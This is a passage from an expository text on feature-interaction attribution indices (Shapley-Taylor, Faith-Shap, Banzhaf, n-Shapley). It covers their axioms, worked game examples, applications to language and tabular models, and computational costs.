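The index satisfies all five. It is linear because discrete derivatives are linear, and symmetric because averaging over all orderings treats every feature alike. If a subset contains a dummy and at least one other feature, its joint effect is zero, because the other features have the same joint effect with or without the dummy. Efficiency and interaction distribution follow from the way the index divides dividends. Efficiency also holds for each ordering separately, because the dividend of any subset with k or more features goes entirely to one subset of size k. Averaging over only a sample of orderings therefore still gives scores with the correct total.

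### Why no other index satisfies them

A linear index's scores on the unanimity games u_T determine its scores on every game, so we only need to prove the result for u_T.

Take k = 2 and T = {A, B, C}, in an input that may have many more features. Features outside T contribute nothing, so by the dummy axiom every subset that includes one of them scores 0. This leaves three single features and three pairs. By symmetry the single features share one score, α, and the pairs share another, β. Efficiency requires

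3α + 3β = 1

This is one equation with two unknowns, and the four standard axioms don't constrain α and β any further. Both α = 1/3 with β = 0 and α = 1 with β = −2/3 satisfy them. The interaction distribution axiom sets α to 0, so β must be 1/3.

In general, if T has k features or more, interaction distribution gives 0 to all of T's subsets with fewer than k features. The C(|T|, k) subsets of size k have equal scores by symmetry, and these scores sum to 1 by efficiency, so each is 1/C(|T|, k). If T has fewer than k features, all its proper subsets score 0, and T itself must score 1. These are the scores that the Shapley-Taylor index gives.

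For k = 1, the fifth axiom has no effect because no non-empty subset has fewer than one feature. The proof then reduces to the one for the Shapley value.

Other rules satisfy the first four axioms. Dhamdhere and colleagues mention one in a footnote that applies the Shapley value twice. It treats one feature's Shapley value as a new game and divides that value among the features again. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn calculate that when T has t features, each single feature in T receives 1/t² of T's dividend and each pair receives 2/t². For "not good", where the dividends are −1, 3 and −4, each word receives a quarter of the −4 and the pair receives half. The scores are −2 for "not", 2 for "good" and −2 for the pair, which also sum to −2.

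Lundstrom and Razaviyayn split the interaction distribution axiom into two requirements. The first, a weaker axiom they call the "baseline test for interactions", is that the dividend of a subset with at most k features stays with that subset. This alone rules out the double Shapley value, which credits part of a pure pair effect to the individual words. The second is that the dividends of subsets larger than k go only to subsets of size k. The first requirement is easy to accept, since the index has a score for each subset of up to k features. The second is closer to a convention. At k = 2, a triple's dividend has to go somewhere, but nothing in the model determines that the pairs should get all of it and the single features none.

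Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge that the scores for subsets of size k mix effects of different sizes, but reply that the Shapley value mixes them more, since it folds every interaction into the scores of single features. They add that a larger k reduces the mixing but requires more computation and a longer explanation. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, object that the axiom makes the scores for smaller subsets less informative, because those scores are computed with no features outside the subset present.

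### The Taylor series behind the name

A Taylor series describes a function by its value and derivatives at one point. A game has outputs only for whole coalitions, so it first needs an extension to the values in between. The multilinear extension keeps each feature i independently with probability x_i and takes the expected output:

f(x) = Σ_S v(S) Π_{i ∈ S} x_i Π_{i ∉ S} (1 − x_i)

For "not good", with x as the probability of keeping "not" and y as the probability of keeping "good", this is

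f(x, y) = −x(1 − y) + 3(1 − x)y − 2xy = −x + 3y − 4xy

In any game, the coefficients are the dividends, because the random masking leaves every member of a set T unmasked with probability Π_{i ∈ T} x_i, and T contributes a(T) when that happens.

Now give every feature the same probability t, and write g(t) for the expected output. As t goes from 0 to 1, g goes from v(∅) to v(N). Expanding g at t = 0 and stopping before order k gives

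v(N) − v(∅) = Σ_{j=1}^{k−1} g^(j)(0)/j! + ∫₀¹ [(1 − t)^{k−1}/(k−1)!] g^(k)(t) dt

where g^(j) is the j-th derivative. Each term in the sum is the total of all dividends of size j, and its parts are the Shapley-Taylor scores below order k. The integral is the remainder, which stands for everything the earlier terms leave out. It separates into one piece for each subset S of size k:

I_k(S) = ∫₀¹ k(1 − t)^{k−1} ∂_S f(t, …, t) dt

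The symbol ∂_S means one derivative for each feature in S. No feature appears twice, since f contains no squares. *Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index* (2024) describes the analogy the same way: scores for subsets of fewer than k features capture only that subset's interaction, while scores for subsets of k features also include higher-order interactions.

The derivative ∂_S f(t, …, t) is the average joint effect of S when each other feature is present with probability t. In the majority game it is 1 − 2t for a pair, since the pair's joint effect falls from 1 to −1 when the third feature joins. The integral of 2(1 − t)(1 − 2t) from 0 to 1 is 1/3, the same score we found above by counting orders. At k = 1 the weight k(1 − t)^{k−1} is constant, and the formula becomes Guillermo Owen's 1972 result that the Shapley value is the average slope of f along the diagonal.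 For "good" the slope is 3 − 4t, which averages 1.

Averaging over random orders and computing the Taylor remainder are the same calculation. If every feature arrives at a random time between 0 and 1, the first of the k features in S arrives at time t with density k(1 − t)^{k−1}, and each feature outside S is then already present with probability t. The average share of other features present is therefore 1/(k + 1), which is a half for the Shapley value, a third for pairs at k = 2 and a quarter for triples at k = 3. So even the top-order scores give more weight to contexts in which most of the input is masked, and increasingly so as k grows.

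The Taylor series analogy can mislead about the size of the remainder. People usually evaluate a truncated Taylor series close to the point of expansion, where the remainder is small. Here we expand around the fully masked input but evaluate at the complete input, so the remainder can be as large as all the earlier terms together.

### Reading pair scores in an OR and a large majority

An OR of ten features shows how far the single scores can exceed the model's output. The model outputs 1 if any feature is present, and k is 2. Each feature alone raises the output from 0 to 1, so each single score is 1. When no other features are present (T = ∅), two features have a joint effect of 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. When any other feature is present, the output is already 1 and their joint effect is 0. Only T = ∅ therefore contributes to the closed form, with weight k/n = 2/10, so each pair scores −0.2.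 The single scores sum to 10, which is 9 more than the output, and the 45 pair scores sum to −9, which brings the total to 1.

The 55 scores are a great improvement on 1,023 dividends of alternating sign. They take only two values, and their signs correctly show that each feature is enough alone and that any two are redundant. Their sizes are harder to interpret. In an OR of m features, each pair scores −2/m, which is −0.02 for a hundred features. Each pair score is tiny next to the single scores of 1, but the 4,950 pairs together subtract 99 from the total. A reader who looks only for the largest pairs would miss the redundancy that dominates the model.

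The scores also do not reproduce the output when only part of the input is present. Efficiency guarantees the sum only for the full input. If only two features of the ten-way OR are present, the scores for them and their pair add up to 1 + 1 − 0.2 = 1.8, while the model outputs 1.

Large majority games raise a different difficulty, because their pair scores are shares of the effects of larger groups. Dhamdhere and colleagues point out that with n features, the single scores at k = 2 are all 0 and each pair scores 2/(n(n − 1)). They rightly conclude that a majority is entirely a matter of interaction. But with eleven features, each pair scores 1/55 even though a majority needs six features. A pair's score is therefore not evidence that the two features do anything as a pair.

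### Sentiment, house prices and reading comprehension

Dhamdhere and colleagues describe their contribution as mainly theoretical, but they tried the index on three models. All three trials concentrated on pairs.

The sentiment model was trained on movie reviews and was a convolutional neural network, which scans text in short windows. The researchers computed scores for a hundred test sentences, looked for word pairs with large interactions and published five examples. Each score is a fraction of the total change in the output.

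| Review text | Pair's score | The researchers' interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed" | 0.778 | Negation |
| "Watching these eccentrics is both inspiring and pure joy" | 0.1 | "Both" intensifies "inspiring" |
| "A crisp psychological drama" | 0.48 | "Crisp" gains force from opening the review |
| "With three excellent principal singers" | −0.224 | The joint effect opposes the single effects |
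| "Australian actor/director John Polson" and "a terrific effort" | −0.545 | The model discounts praise in the third person |

The "crisp" example is the most informative because the other word in the pair, "A", has a single score of almost zero, so someone reading only the single scores would have no reason to look at it. The researchers infer that "A" marks the beginning of the review. This explanation and their account of third-person praise are both plausible, but they did not test either, for instance by moving "crisp" to the middle of the sentence. They also chose the five examples because they were interesting, so the table doesn't show how often large scores correspond to a recognisable pattern of language.

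The house-price model was a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The data were 506 Boston housing records with thirteen features each, split into 385 for training and 121 for testing. Thirteen features have 8,192 coalitions, few enough to compute every score exactly. The main result was that the joint effect opposed the single effects in most of the influential pairs, which is the redundancy already described.

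The reading-comprehension trial used QANet, a model that answers a question by selecting a span of words from a paragraph. Earlier analyses had examined whether such models ignored important words in the question. Pair scores can also show which words in the paragraph a question word interacts with. In one of the two published examples, "percentage" in the question interacted with "percent" in the paragraph. In the other, "total touchdowns" interacted with the same phrase in the paragraph. Pairs are the natural unit for this task because a match needs one word from the question and one from the paragraph.

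*Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024) uses the index's name for a simpler quantity. The paper studies the language models GPT-2 and BERT, a speech model and image classifiers. It measures each pair's joint effect in a single context, with all the other features present, and divides the size of that effect by the size of the unmasked output. This takes four model evaluations per pair and discards the sign. BERT showed stronger interactions between words of the same idiom than between other words, while GPT-2 did so mainly when the words were further apart. These comparisons are still valid because every pair was measured the same way, but the numbers are not Shapley-Taylor scores. For the OR of ten features, this measure is 0 for every pair, because the other eight features already hold the output at 1, whereas the index gives −0.2. Published "Shapley-Taylor"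 values can therefore come from different formulas, so it is worth checking which one was used before comparing them.

### Selecting features first, and what that can miss

Reviews and paragraphs have too many words for the closed form. In those two trials Dhamdhere and colleagues first ran Integrated Gradients, a single-feature attribution method, and then computed pair scores only among the most influential words. Integrated Gradients moves the input in a straight line from a baseline x′ to its actual value x and averages the model's sensitivity to each feature along the way:

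IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

F is the model, and α is the fraction of the path covered. The method needs gradients at a modest number of points on the path, which takes far less computation than running the model on 2^n coalitions. The exact index needs 1,024 evaluations when ten words are selected.

Selecting features by their single-feature scores can hide interactions from the analyst. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, give the example of a network that computes an exclusive or (XOR), whose output is high when exactly one of two features is on and low otherwise. With a baseline of two zeros, Integrated Gradients gives the input with both features on the same attributions as the input with both off, which are all 0 because that input is the baseline. A selection step would therefore discard both features, although the dividends are 1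 for each feature alone and −2 for the pair.

Shapley values, which Dhamdhere and colleagues suggest as an alternative for the selection, also fail here because each feature scores 1 − 2/2 = 0. In machine learning, this problem is called myopia. *Quantifying and Visualizing Attribute Interactions* uses the term for methods that evaluate attributes one at a time and so underestimate those that are informative only together, and it also uses XOR as the example.

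Interactions can also disappear in less contrived cases than XOR. Suppose "good" alone adds 2 to a sentiment score instead of 3, and its joint effect with "not" is still −4. Its Shapley value is then 2 − 4/2 = 0, so a selection by Shapley value would drop "good" and the negation with it. A feature is at risk whenever its single effect and its share of the joint effects cancel, which tends to happen with negation. A feature that matters only through a positive interaction is safe, like the two multiplied inputs that each have a Shapley value of one half.

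One precaution is to also measure each feature's effect on its own, which takes only n + 1 evaluations, and keep any feature that ranks high on either list. This would retain both XOR features and the word "good", but it can still fail when effects cancel among three or more features.

The analyst also has to decide whether to mask the words outside the selection or leave them in place. Masking them shows how the selected words combine in isolation, and the scores sum to the output on the selected words alone, minus v(∅). Leaving them in place shows how the selected words combine in the actual sentence, and the scores sum to v(N) minus the output on the unselected words. The two choices define different games, so they can give the same word different scores. In the original example, when "not" is outside the selection, "good" scores −1 if "not" stays in place and 3 if it is masked.

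## Choosing between interaction indices

For the three-feature majority game at order 2, the Shapley-Taylor index gives single scores of 0 and pair scores of 1/3. Faith-Shap, an alternative index that Tsai and colleagues introduced, gives single scores of 1/3 and pair scores of 0. Someone who saw scores from only one index would conclude either that the game is all interaction or that it has none, depending on the index. Both sets of scores add up to the output of 1, and both indices satisfy linearity, dummy, symmetry and efficiency.

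### Why the four axioms no longer settle the answer

In the uniqueness proof for the Shapley-Taylor index, the four axioms left two unknowns but only one equation once pairs received scores. For a set T of t features, with a share α of its dividend for each single feature and a share β for each pair, the equation is

t·α + [t(t−1)/2]·β = 1

Every further order adds an unknown and no equation, so each index needs a requirement of its own.

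The axioms still determine each feature's total. Suppose the analyst splits every pair's score equally between its two features and adds the halves to the single scores. Each feature in T then has a total of α + (t−1)β/2, which the equation makes equal to 1/t for any α. Any index that satisfies the four axioms therefore gives the Shapley values when its pair scores are split this way. The indices differ in how much of a feature's Shapley value they assign to the feature alone and how much to its groups.

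### Two indices that give up efficiency

Guillermo Owen proposed a score for pairs in 1972, and Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens extended it to subsets of any size in 1999. Their Shapley interaction index replaces efficiency with the recursive axiom. Under this axiom, the score of a pair {i, j} equals the score of i when j is always present minus the score of i when j is always absent. In the majority game, if B is always present, either A or C completes the majority, so A's Shapley value is 1/2. If B is always absent, the majority requires both A and C, so A's Shapley value is again 1/2 and the pair {A, B} scores 0.

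The same step leads from pairs to triples and beyond, so the single scores determine all the others. Starting from Shapley values, the result is

I(S) = Σ_{T ⊆ N∖S} [|T|! (n−|T|−|S|)! / (n−|S|+1)!] · Δ_S v(T)

Dhamdhere and colleagues describe an equivalent random process. They fuse the members of S into one artificial feature, put it in a random order with the other features, and compute the joint effect of S on the features before it. In the unanimity game u_T, that effect is 1 if the fused feature comes after all the other members of T. With |S| = s, this has probability 1/(t−s+1), which is the share of T's dividend that S receives.

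These shares add up to more than the dividend. The single-feature scores are Shapley values, which already account for the whole prediction, so the pair scores are extra. If a model outputs 1 only when all ten of its features are present, each of the 45 pairs scores 1/9, adding 5 to the total. In general, the pair scores of an n-way product add up to n/2, so no fixed factor can correct the sum. Dhamdhere and colleagues also summed the index over all subsets in majority games of increasing size. The totals grew without limit and kept changing sign, although the output on the full input was always 1.

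The Banzhaf interaction index, from the same 1999 paper, starts the recursion from Banzhaf values, which average a feature's marginal contributions over all coalitions with equal weight:

I(S) = (1/2^{n−|S|}) Σ_{T ⊆ N∖S} Δ_S v(T)

Every other feature is then present with probability one half, so S receives 1/2^{t−s} of T's dividend. Efficiency fails even for single features. The index instead satisfies generalised 2-efficiency, which requires that when two features are merged into one, the merged feature's score equals the sum of their separate scores. The same must hold when each of them belongs to a larger group.

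Patel, Strobel and Zick (2020), in *High Dimensional Model Explanations*, defend the Banzhaf index because it gives a merged pair of features the sum of their separate scores. One program may keep "isn't" as a single token while another splits it into "is" and "n't", and they argue that the total score should be the same either way. Suppose "take", "it" and "easy" contribute 3 when all three are present and nothing otherwise. Each word's Banzhaf value is 3/4, and a fused token "take it" would score 3/2, the sum of its two words' values. Each word's Shapley value is 1, but the fused token's is 3/2 rather than 2. However, fusing "take" and "it" also raises the Banzhaf value of "easy" from 3/4 to 3/2, so the explanation still depends on where the program splits the text.

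Patel and colleagues also require monotonicity. If a set's joint effect is at least as large in one model as in another in every context, and larger in some context, its score must be higher in the first model. The Shapley-Taylor index violates this for sets of fewer than k features. In the model c·x₁x₂x₃, where each x is 1 if its feature is present and 0 if not, the pair {1, 2} scores 0 at k = 3 for every c, even though the pair's joint effect is c whenever feature 3 is present. The pair's Banzhaf score is c/2, which increases with c.

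### Two indices that keep the sum

Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, restore efficiency by correcting the lower orders. The n in the name of their n-Shapley values is the order of explanation, written k here. Subsets of size k keep their Shapley interaction scores I(S). A smaller subset starts from its score at order k − 1 and receives an adjustment:

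Φ_k(S) = Φ_{k−1}(S) + B_{k−|S|} · Σ I(S ∪ K)

The sum runs over all sets K outside S that bring the total size to k. The B's are the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence from number theory that begins here with B₁ = −1/2 and B₂ = 1/6. They are the coefficients that make the scores sum correctly. At k = 2, the formula subtracts half of each pair's score from the score of each feature in the pair. *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) lists the same index under the name k-SII.

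Faith-Shap starts from a different property of the Shapley value. A regression that predicts v(S) by adding up single scores within S produces exactly the Shapley values, provided it weights the coalitions in a particular way. Tsai and colleagues keep the weights and let the regression use larger subsets too. Faith-Shap is the list of scores I(T), for subsets of at most k features, that minimises

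Σ_S μ(S) · [v(S) − Σ_{T ⊆ S, |T| ≤ k} I(T)]²

with μ(S) = (n−1) / [C(n,|S|) · |S| · (n−|S|)], and with an exact match required on the empty and the full input. The exact match at the two ends is what guarantees efficiency. Among all indices that come from a weighted regression of this kind, Faith-Shap is the only one that satisfies the four axioms.

In the majority game, symmetry means that all single features have the same score α and all pairs have the same score β. The scores must sum to 1 for the full input, so 3α + 3β = 1. The predicted output is therefore α for one feature and 2α + β = α + 1/3 for two, while the true outputs are 0 and 1. With three features, the regression weights these two sizes equally, so it minimises α² + (α − 2/3)². The minimum is at α = 1/3, so β = 0.

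*TT-FSI* (2026) writes a Faith-Shap score as the subset's own dividend plus a correction term, which collects shares of the dividends of larger sets. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, tabulate such shares for every index here except Banzhaf. At order 2, a set with t ≥ 2 features passes on these fractions of its dividend:

| Index | To each single feature | To each pair | For t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
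| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 2/(t(t−1)) | 0 and 1/45 |
| Shapley interaction | 1/t | 1/(t−1) | 1/10 and 1/9 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 1/2^(t−1) | 1/2^(t−2) | 1/512 and 1/256 |
| n-Shapley | −(t−2)/(2t) | 1/(t−1) | −2/5 and 1/9 |
| Faith-Shap | −2(t−2)/(t(t+1)) | 6/(t(t+1)) | −8/55 and 3/55 |

The negative shares come from efficiency, which requires the shares of a dividend to sum to that dividend. When an index gives the pairs more than the whole dividend, the single features must together receive a negative share. This share can be large with n-Shapley values. For a ten-feature set, the pairs receive five times the set's dividend in total, and the single features receive minus four times.

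The pair scores differ because the indices average a pair's joint effect over different contexts. Suppose every other feature is present with probability x. The Banzhaf index fixes x at one half, while the Shapley interaction index and n-Shapley values draw x uniformly between 0 and 1. Faith-Shap draws x with density 6x(1−x), which gives more weight to values near one half. The mean of x is one half for all of these indices and one third for the Shapley-Taylor index.

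### The same games under five indices

Dhamdhere and colleagues compare indices on x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c·x₁x₂x₃, a linear model with one three-way term. The next table shows the order-2 scores for this model, for the majority game, and for an eleven-player game that Tsai and colleagues use to argue against the Shapley-Taylor index. Each cell gives the score of a single feature, then the score of a pair.

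| Index | Linear model with a cross | Three-feature majority | Eleven players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 1 and c/3 | 0 and 1/3 | 0 and 0 |
| Shapley interaction | 1 + c/3 and c/2 | 1/3 and 0 | 0 and −0.1 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 1 + c/4 and c/2 | 1/2 and 0 | 0.009 and −0.213 |
| n-Shapley | 1 − c/6 and c/2 | 1/3 and 0 | 0.5 and −0.1 |
| Faith-Shap | 1 − c/6 and c/2 | 1/3 and 0 | 0.95 and −0.191 |

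For the linear model, Dhamdhere and colleagues expect 1 for each feature and an equal split of c among the pairs, which is what their index gives. They object that correcting the Shapley interaction index for efficiency can make the single scores negative. The corrected score is 1 − c/6, which turns negative once c exceeds 6. (Their paper prints 1 − c/3, but the scores would then add up to 3 + c/2 instead of 3 + c.)

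The objection applies to Faith-Shap as well. With c = 12, the model outputs 1 with one feature present, 2 with two and 15 with all three. Faith-Shap scores each feature −1 and each pair 6. A reader would take the −1 to mean that the feature lowers the output, but no feature ever does. Summing the scores within a coalition predicts −1 for one feature and 4 for two, both off by 2. Shapley-Taylor scores each feature 1 and each pair 4, which predicts 1 for one feature, exactly right, and 6 for two, off by 4. Faith-Shap still fits better, with a total squared error of 24 over the six partly masked inputs, against 48 for Shapley-Taylor.

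In the majority game, Faith-Shap again halves the Shapley-Taylor index's squared error, from 4/3 to 2/3. But it gives the same scores to a model that adds 1/3 per feature and has no interactions. Dhamdhere and colleagues criticise the Shapley interaction index for reporting no pair effects in a game where features matter only in combination, and Faith-Shap has the same fault here. With an odd number of features, it gives every pair in a majority game a score of 0, because the positive joint effects in small contexts cancel the negative ones in large contexts. The Shapley-Taylor index gives the majority game and the additive model different scores, but it gives the majority game the same scores as a game in which each pair present adds 1/3 and the triple adds nothing.

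### Eleven workers and a list of zeros

In the game of Tsai and colleagues, eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person contributes 1, and each pair loses p to poor cooperation:

v(S) = 0 if |S| ≤ 1, and v(S) = |S| − p · C(|S|, 2) otherwise

At p = 0.2, five or six people produce 3, and all eleven produce 11 − 0.2 × 55 = 0. The Shapley-Taylor index gives every person and every pair a score of 0. A person's score is what they produce alone, which is 0. The 55 pair scores must then sum to 0 by efficiency, and they are equal by symmetry, so each is 0. A game in which nobody ever produces anything has the same scores.

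Faith-Shap gives 0.95 to each person and −0.191 to each pair, close to the 1 and −0.2 in the rule. These scores predict about 2.86 for five or six people. The only large error is for a person alone, where they predict 0.95 instead of 0.

The problem arises because the Shapley-Taylor index takes all its single scores from the one-person coalitions. The exception that one person alone produces nothing affects only these 11 of the 2,048 coalitions, but it determines all the single scores, and the pair scores have to make up the difference. The failure looks dramatic at p = 0.2 because the total is 0, but it also occurs at p = 0.1. There, each pair scores +0.1, as if working together helped, although every additional pair lowers the total by 0.1. Faith-Shap gives each pair −0.091.

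The signs are reversed in a second game, where a family of eleven can build wind turbines that earn 3 each. Building x turbines costs x + 2 log(x+1), so the cost per turbine falls as more members take part. A member who joins alone pays nothing because the family already owns one turbine. The falling cost suggests that pair effects should be positive, and Faith-Shap gives 1.20 to each member and 0.07 to each pair. Shapley-Taylor gives 3 to each member and −0.29 to each pair, because the free turbine makes the individual scores too high and negative pair scores offset this.

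Something similar could happen with a sentiment model. It is trained on whole sentences, so its output may be unusual when all but one word is masked, and the Shapley-Taylor scores for single words depend entirely on such inputs. Tsai and colleagues applied Faith-Shap to BERT, a language model they had trained to classify film reviews from the first two sentences. In "I have Never forgot this movie", "Never" and "forgot" each had a negative score, and their pair scored 0.818. In a review where the film's "only good element" was that it did not take itself seriously, "only" and "good" each had a positive score, and their pair scored −0.375. These examples match ordinary reading, but the researchers selected them as interesting and did not show Shapley-Taylor scores for the same sentences, so we cannot tell from them which index explains text better.

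### What the Shapley-Taylor index offers in return

A person working alone produces nothing, so an individual score of 0 is correct if the score measures what one person produces alone. Tsai and colleagues argue for a score near 1 because they want it to reflect what people add to larger groups. The choice depends on what an individual score should mean, which can't be determined from the game itself.

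Shapley-Taylor scores for sets of fewer than k features are plain Harsanyi dividends, so they take little computation, exclude the effects of larger sets, and stay the same when the analyst raises k. With n-Shapley values and Faith-Shap, the scores for these smaller sets can change whenever k increases, because the analyst is fitting a different model each time.

Raising k also reveals what went wrong in the eleven-player game. At k = 3 and p = 0.2, the Shapley-Taylor scores are 0 for each person, 1.8 for each pair and −0.6 for each triple. The 1.8 is what two people produce together. The pairs total 99 and the triples −99, which shows that large effects cancel. However, the list grows to 231 scores, and the triple scores still mix the dividends of subsets of every size from three to eleven.

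The failure of monotonicity has a similar answer. At k = 3, the pair {1, 2} in c·x₁x₂x₃ scores 0 because the complete list correctly assigns the effect, c, to the triple {1, 2, 3}. Someone who reads only the pair's score would still miss the effect.

These answers support the scores below order k much more than the scores at order k. At k = 2, the scores below order k are those for single features, but most analysts who compute an interaction index want the scores for pairs.

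### When the choice makes no difference

The Shapley-Taylor index, n-Shapley values and Faith-Shap all give a subset its own dividend plus shares of the dividends of sets larger than k. If all sets larger than k have zero dividends, these three indices equal the dividends. In that case, the Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices agree with them on subsets of size k, but at k = 2 their scores for single features still include parts of the pair dividends.

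Bordt and von Luxburg connect this to generalised additive models, which are sums of functions that each depend on only a few columns of a table. If each function depends on at most k columns, the three indices at order k recover the functions' contributions to the prediction, provided the masking doesn't introduce interactions of its own. The result holds when the fill-in values do not depend on the unmasked features, and for conditional fill-ins when the features are independent. For example, suppose the model is x₁ + x₂, both features equal 1, and the data are normally distributed with averages of 0, equal variances and a correlation of 0.5. Given one feature, the conditional expectation of the other is 0.5, so each feature alone gives 1.5 while both together give 2. The pair's dividend is therefore −1, although the model has no interaction term.

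Enouen and Liu prove that Faith-Shap at order k is enough to answer every question about a class of models only if the class has no interactions above order k. They suggest testing this in practice by training an additive model of order k on the same task and checking whether it matches the original. They report that models with single and pair terms often suffice for tabular data, but they found a large gap between the additive and original models when the task was recognising birds in photographs.

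Matching a classifier's predictions with an additive model is stronger evidence that the two work the same way than matching its accuracy. Bordt and von Luxburg measured the degree of interaction in several kinds of classifier on four datasets. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the labels of the most similar examples, tended to be less accurate than additive models without interactions, yet contained very high degrees of interaction. An additive model could therefore match such a classifier's accuracy while working differently. A better test is to train the additive model to reproduce the classifier's outputs, preferably on masked inputs as well.

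With few features, the analyst can check more directly by comparing the indices. Once they have the model's output for every coalition, they can compute all the indices without evaluating the model again, and Bordt and von Luxburg provide a software package that computes the three efficient ones. If the three lists of scores differ, the model has dividends above order k. Agreement is weaker evidence that it has none, because several large dividends could cancel.

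### How much the axioms can justify

Supporters of each index present its extra axiom as natural and the rival's as contrived. Tsai and colleagues call the recursive and interaction distribution axioms "less natural" than Shapley's, and prefer to require that the scores approximate the model. Patel and colleagues prefer monotonicity to linearity. But the approximation requirement also involves a choice, because the best fit depends on how much weight each coalition gets. With eleven features, Faith-Shap gives a coalition of one feature 126 times the weight of a coalition of five. Weighting all coalitions equally produces a different index, Faith-Banzhaf, which does not exactly match the model's output on the full input.

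Il Idrissi and colleagues object that the axioms do not govern the choice of v, and this objection applies equally to scores for groups. They would keep efficiency, because it ties the scores to the quantity the analyst wants to explain. In their example, that quantity is the variance across a dataset of the model X₁ + X₂. The model ignores a third feature, which has correlation ρ with X₁. The third feature's Shapley value is ρ²/4 of the variance, or 16% when ρ = 0.8. The dummy axiom does not prevent this, because knowing the third feature helps predict the output, so it is not a dummy in the game.

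Efficiency alone is little help in choosing an index, however, because the Shapley-Taylor index, n-Shapley values and Faith-Shap all satisfy it and can still disagree about the sign of a pair's interaction. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think a single best method is unlikely to exist, because different combinations of axioms lead to different unique methods, and they recommend choosing by context. The eleven-player game supports their view. Even when an index is provably the only one with certain properties, the analyst still has to decide whether to measure a subset's interaction alone or on average across contexts.

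### Scores with a direction

All the indices so far give the pair {i, j} one number, so they cannot show whether i changes the role of j or j changes the role of i. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) proposes two scores per pair, one in each direction. It treats the attribution of feature i as a game among the other features, with i always present. The score from j to i is the Shapley value of j in that game. The scores directed at i and the effect of i alone add up to i's original attribution.

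If the original attribution is the Shapley value, each of a pair's two directed scores is always half the pair's Shapley-Taylor score at k = 2. In "not good", each word receives −2 from the other. Because the two scores are equal, they don't reveal a direction.

Interaction scores become directed when the original attribution uses the model's gradients or internal attention. For x₁ + x₁x₂² with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0, Integrated Gradients gives a directed score of 1/3 from x₂ to x₁ and 2/3 from x₁ to x₂. Baniecki and colleagues applied an attribution method for attention layers to a small transformer that adds integers. They found that a minus sign contributed 5.38 to the attribution of the number after it, while the number contributed −1.95 to the attribution of the minus sign. Such scores can show how an attribution method arrives at its result, but their direction depends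 on the method as well as the model, and a different method can give the same pair a different balance between the two scores.

### Matching the index to the purpose

An analyst who wants to account exactly for the model's output on every masked input needs the full list of dividends. The three efficient indices all produce this list at k = n, so it doesn't matter which one the analyst chooses. When k < n, an exact account is possible only if all dividends above order k are zero.

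The Shapley-Taylor index suits someone who wants a short list of scores that sum to the prediction, with the smaller effects in pure form, for example to learn what each word does by itself before looking at combinations. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also suggest methods of this type for finding strong interactions of one size. The index's scores at order k need careful reading if the model behaves oddly on nearly empty inputs, and comparing them with the scores at k + 1 shows how much of them comes from larger sets. n-Shapley values are useful to someone who already works with the Shapley interaction index and needs scores that sum to the prediction, but their corrections to the individual scores can be large.

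When the scores have to predict how the model will respond to masking, Faith-Shap is the natural choice among the efficient indices because it minimises the prediction error. Its scores for single features are coefficients in a fitted formula, so the analyst should not present them as the effects of those features on their own. Faith-Banzhaf is a better choice if all masked inputs matter equally and the scores do not have to sum exactly to the total.

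The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices measure only how strongly a given group interacts on average across contexts. They work well for comparing one pair of features with another. The Banzhaf index has an advantage when the boundaries between features are arbitrary, as they are for word pieces. Neither index gives scores that sum to the prediction.

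## How the number of subsets limits computation and reading

Whichever index the analyst chooses, the number of subsets limits both what a computer can calculate and what a person can read. Often only one of these limits is a problem. Shapley values for a table row with 30 columns are only 30 scores, but calculating them exactly takes 2^30 model evaluations, or 124 days at a hundredth of a second each. The same computer can calculate the pair dividends for a 1,000-word article in 83 minutes, but there are 499,500 of them, and reading them at five seconds each would take 694 hours.

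The table gives the counts for other input sizes, again at a hundredth of a second per evaluation:

| Features n | Coalitions 2^n | Time to evaluate them all | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 seconds | 45 | 120 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 3 hours | 190 | 1,140 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 124 days | 435 | 4,060 |
| 100 | 1.27 × 10^30 | 4 × 10^20 years | 4,950 | 161,700 |
| 1,000 | 1.07 × 10^301 | 3 × 10^291 years | 499,500 | 166,167,000 |

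Faster hardware raises the limit only slightly. A thousand computers in parallel can handle about ten more features in the same time, because 2^10 is about a thousand. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact Shapley values at about 20 features. They also point out that each v(S) may take a lot of computation. If masking averages over 100 fill-in rows, every coalition requires 100 model evaluations, and 20 features take twelve days instead of three hours.

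*Approximating the Shapley Value and Shapley Interactions* (Kolpaczki, 2025) gives several reasons to count model evaluations instead of seconds. Running time depends on the programming language and the hardware, and with a large model the arithmetic between evaluations adds little to it. Some users also pay a company for each query to a model it hosts. At a tenth of a cent per query, evaluating all coalitions of 20 features would cost about $1,050, and evaluating all coalitions of 30 features would cost more than a million dollars.

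### Which scores are cheap

Computing the dividend of one subset of s features takes 2^s evaluations, regardless of the input's length. A three-word subset takes eight evaluations whether the input has ten words or 1,000, while a 20-word subset takes over a million.

Calculating all the small dividends together reduces the computation further, because they share evaluations. A pair's dividend uses four outputs, but other pairs also use three of them, so each pair adds only one new evaluation. With 100 features, all dividends up to pairs take 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 evaluations, or 51 seconds. Adding the triples raises the count to 166,751, or 28 minutes.

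The Shapley-Taylor scores below order k are these dividends, so they need just as few model outputs. At order k, even a single score needs all 2^n outputs, because every coalition's output has a non-zero weight in the score. For k = 2, scoring one pair therefore takes as many model evaluations as scoring all of them.

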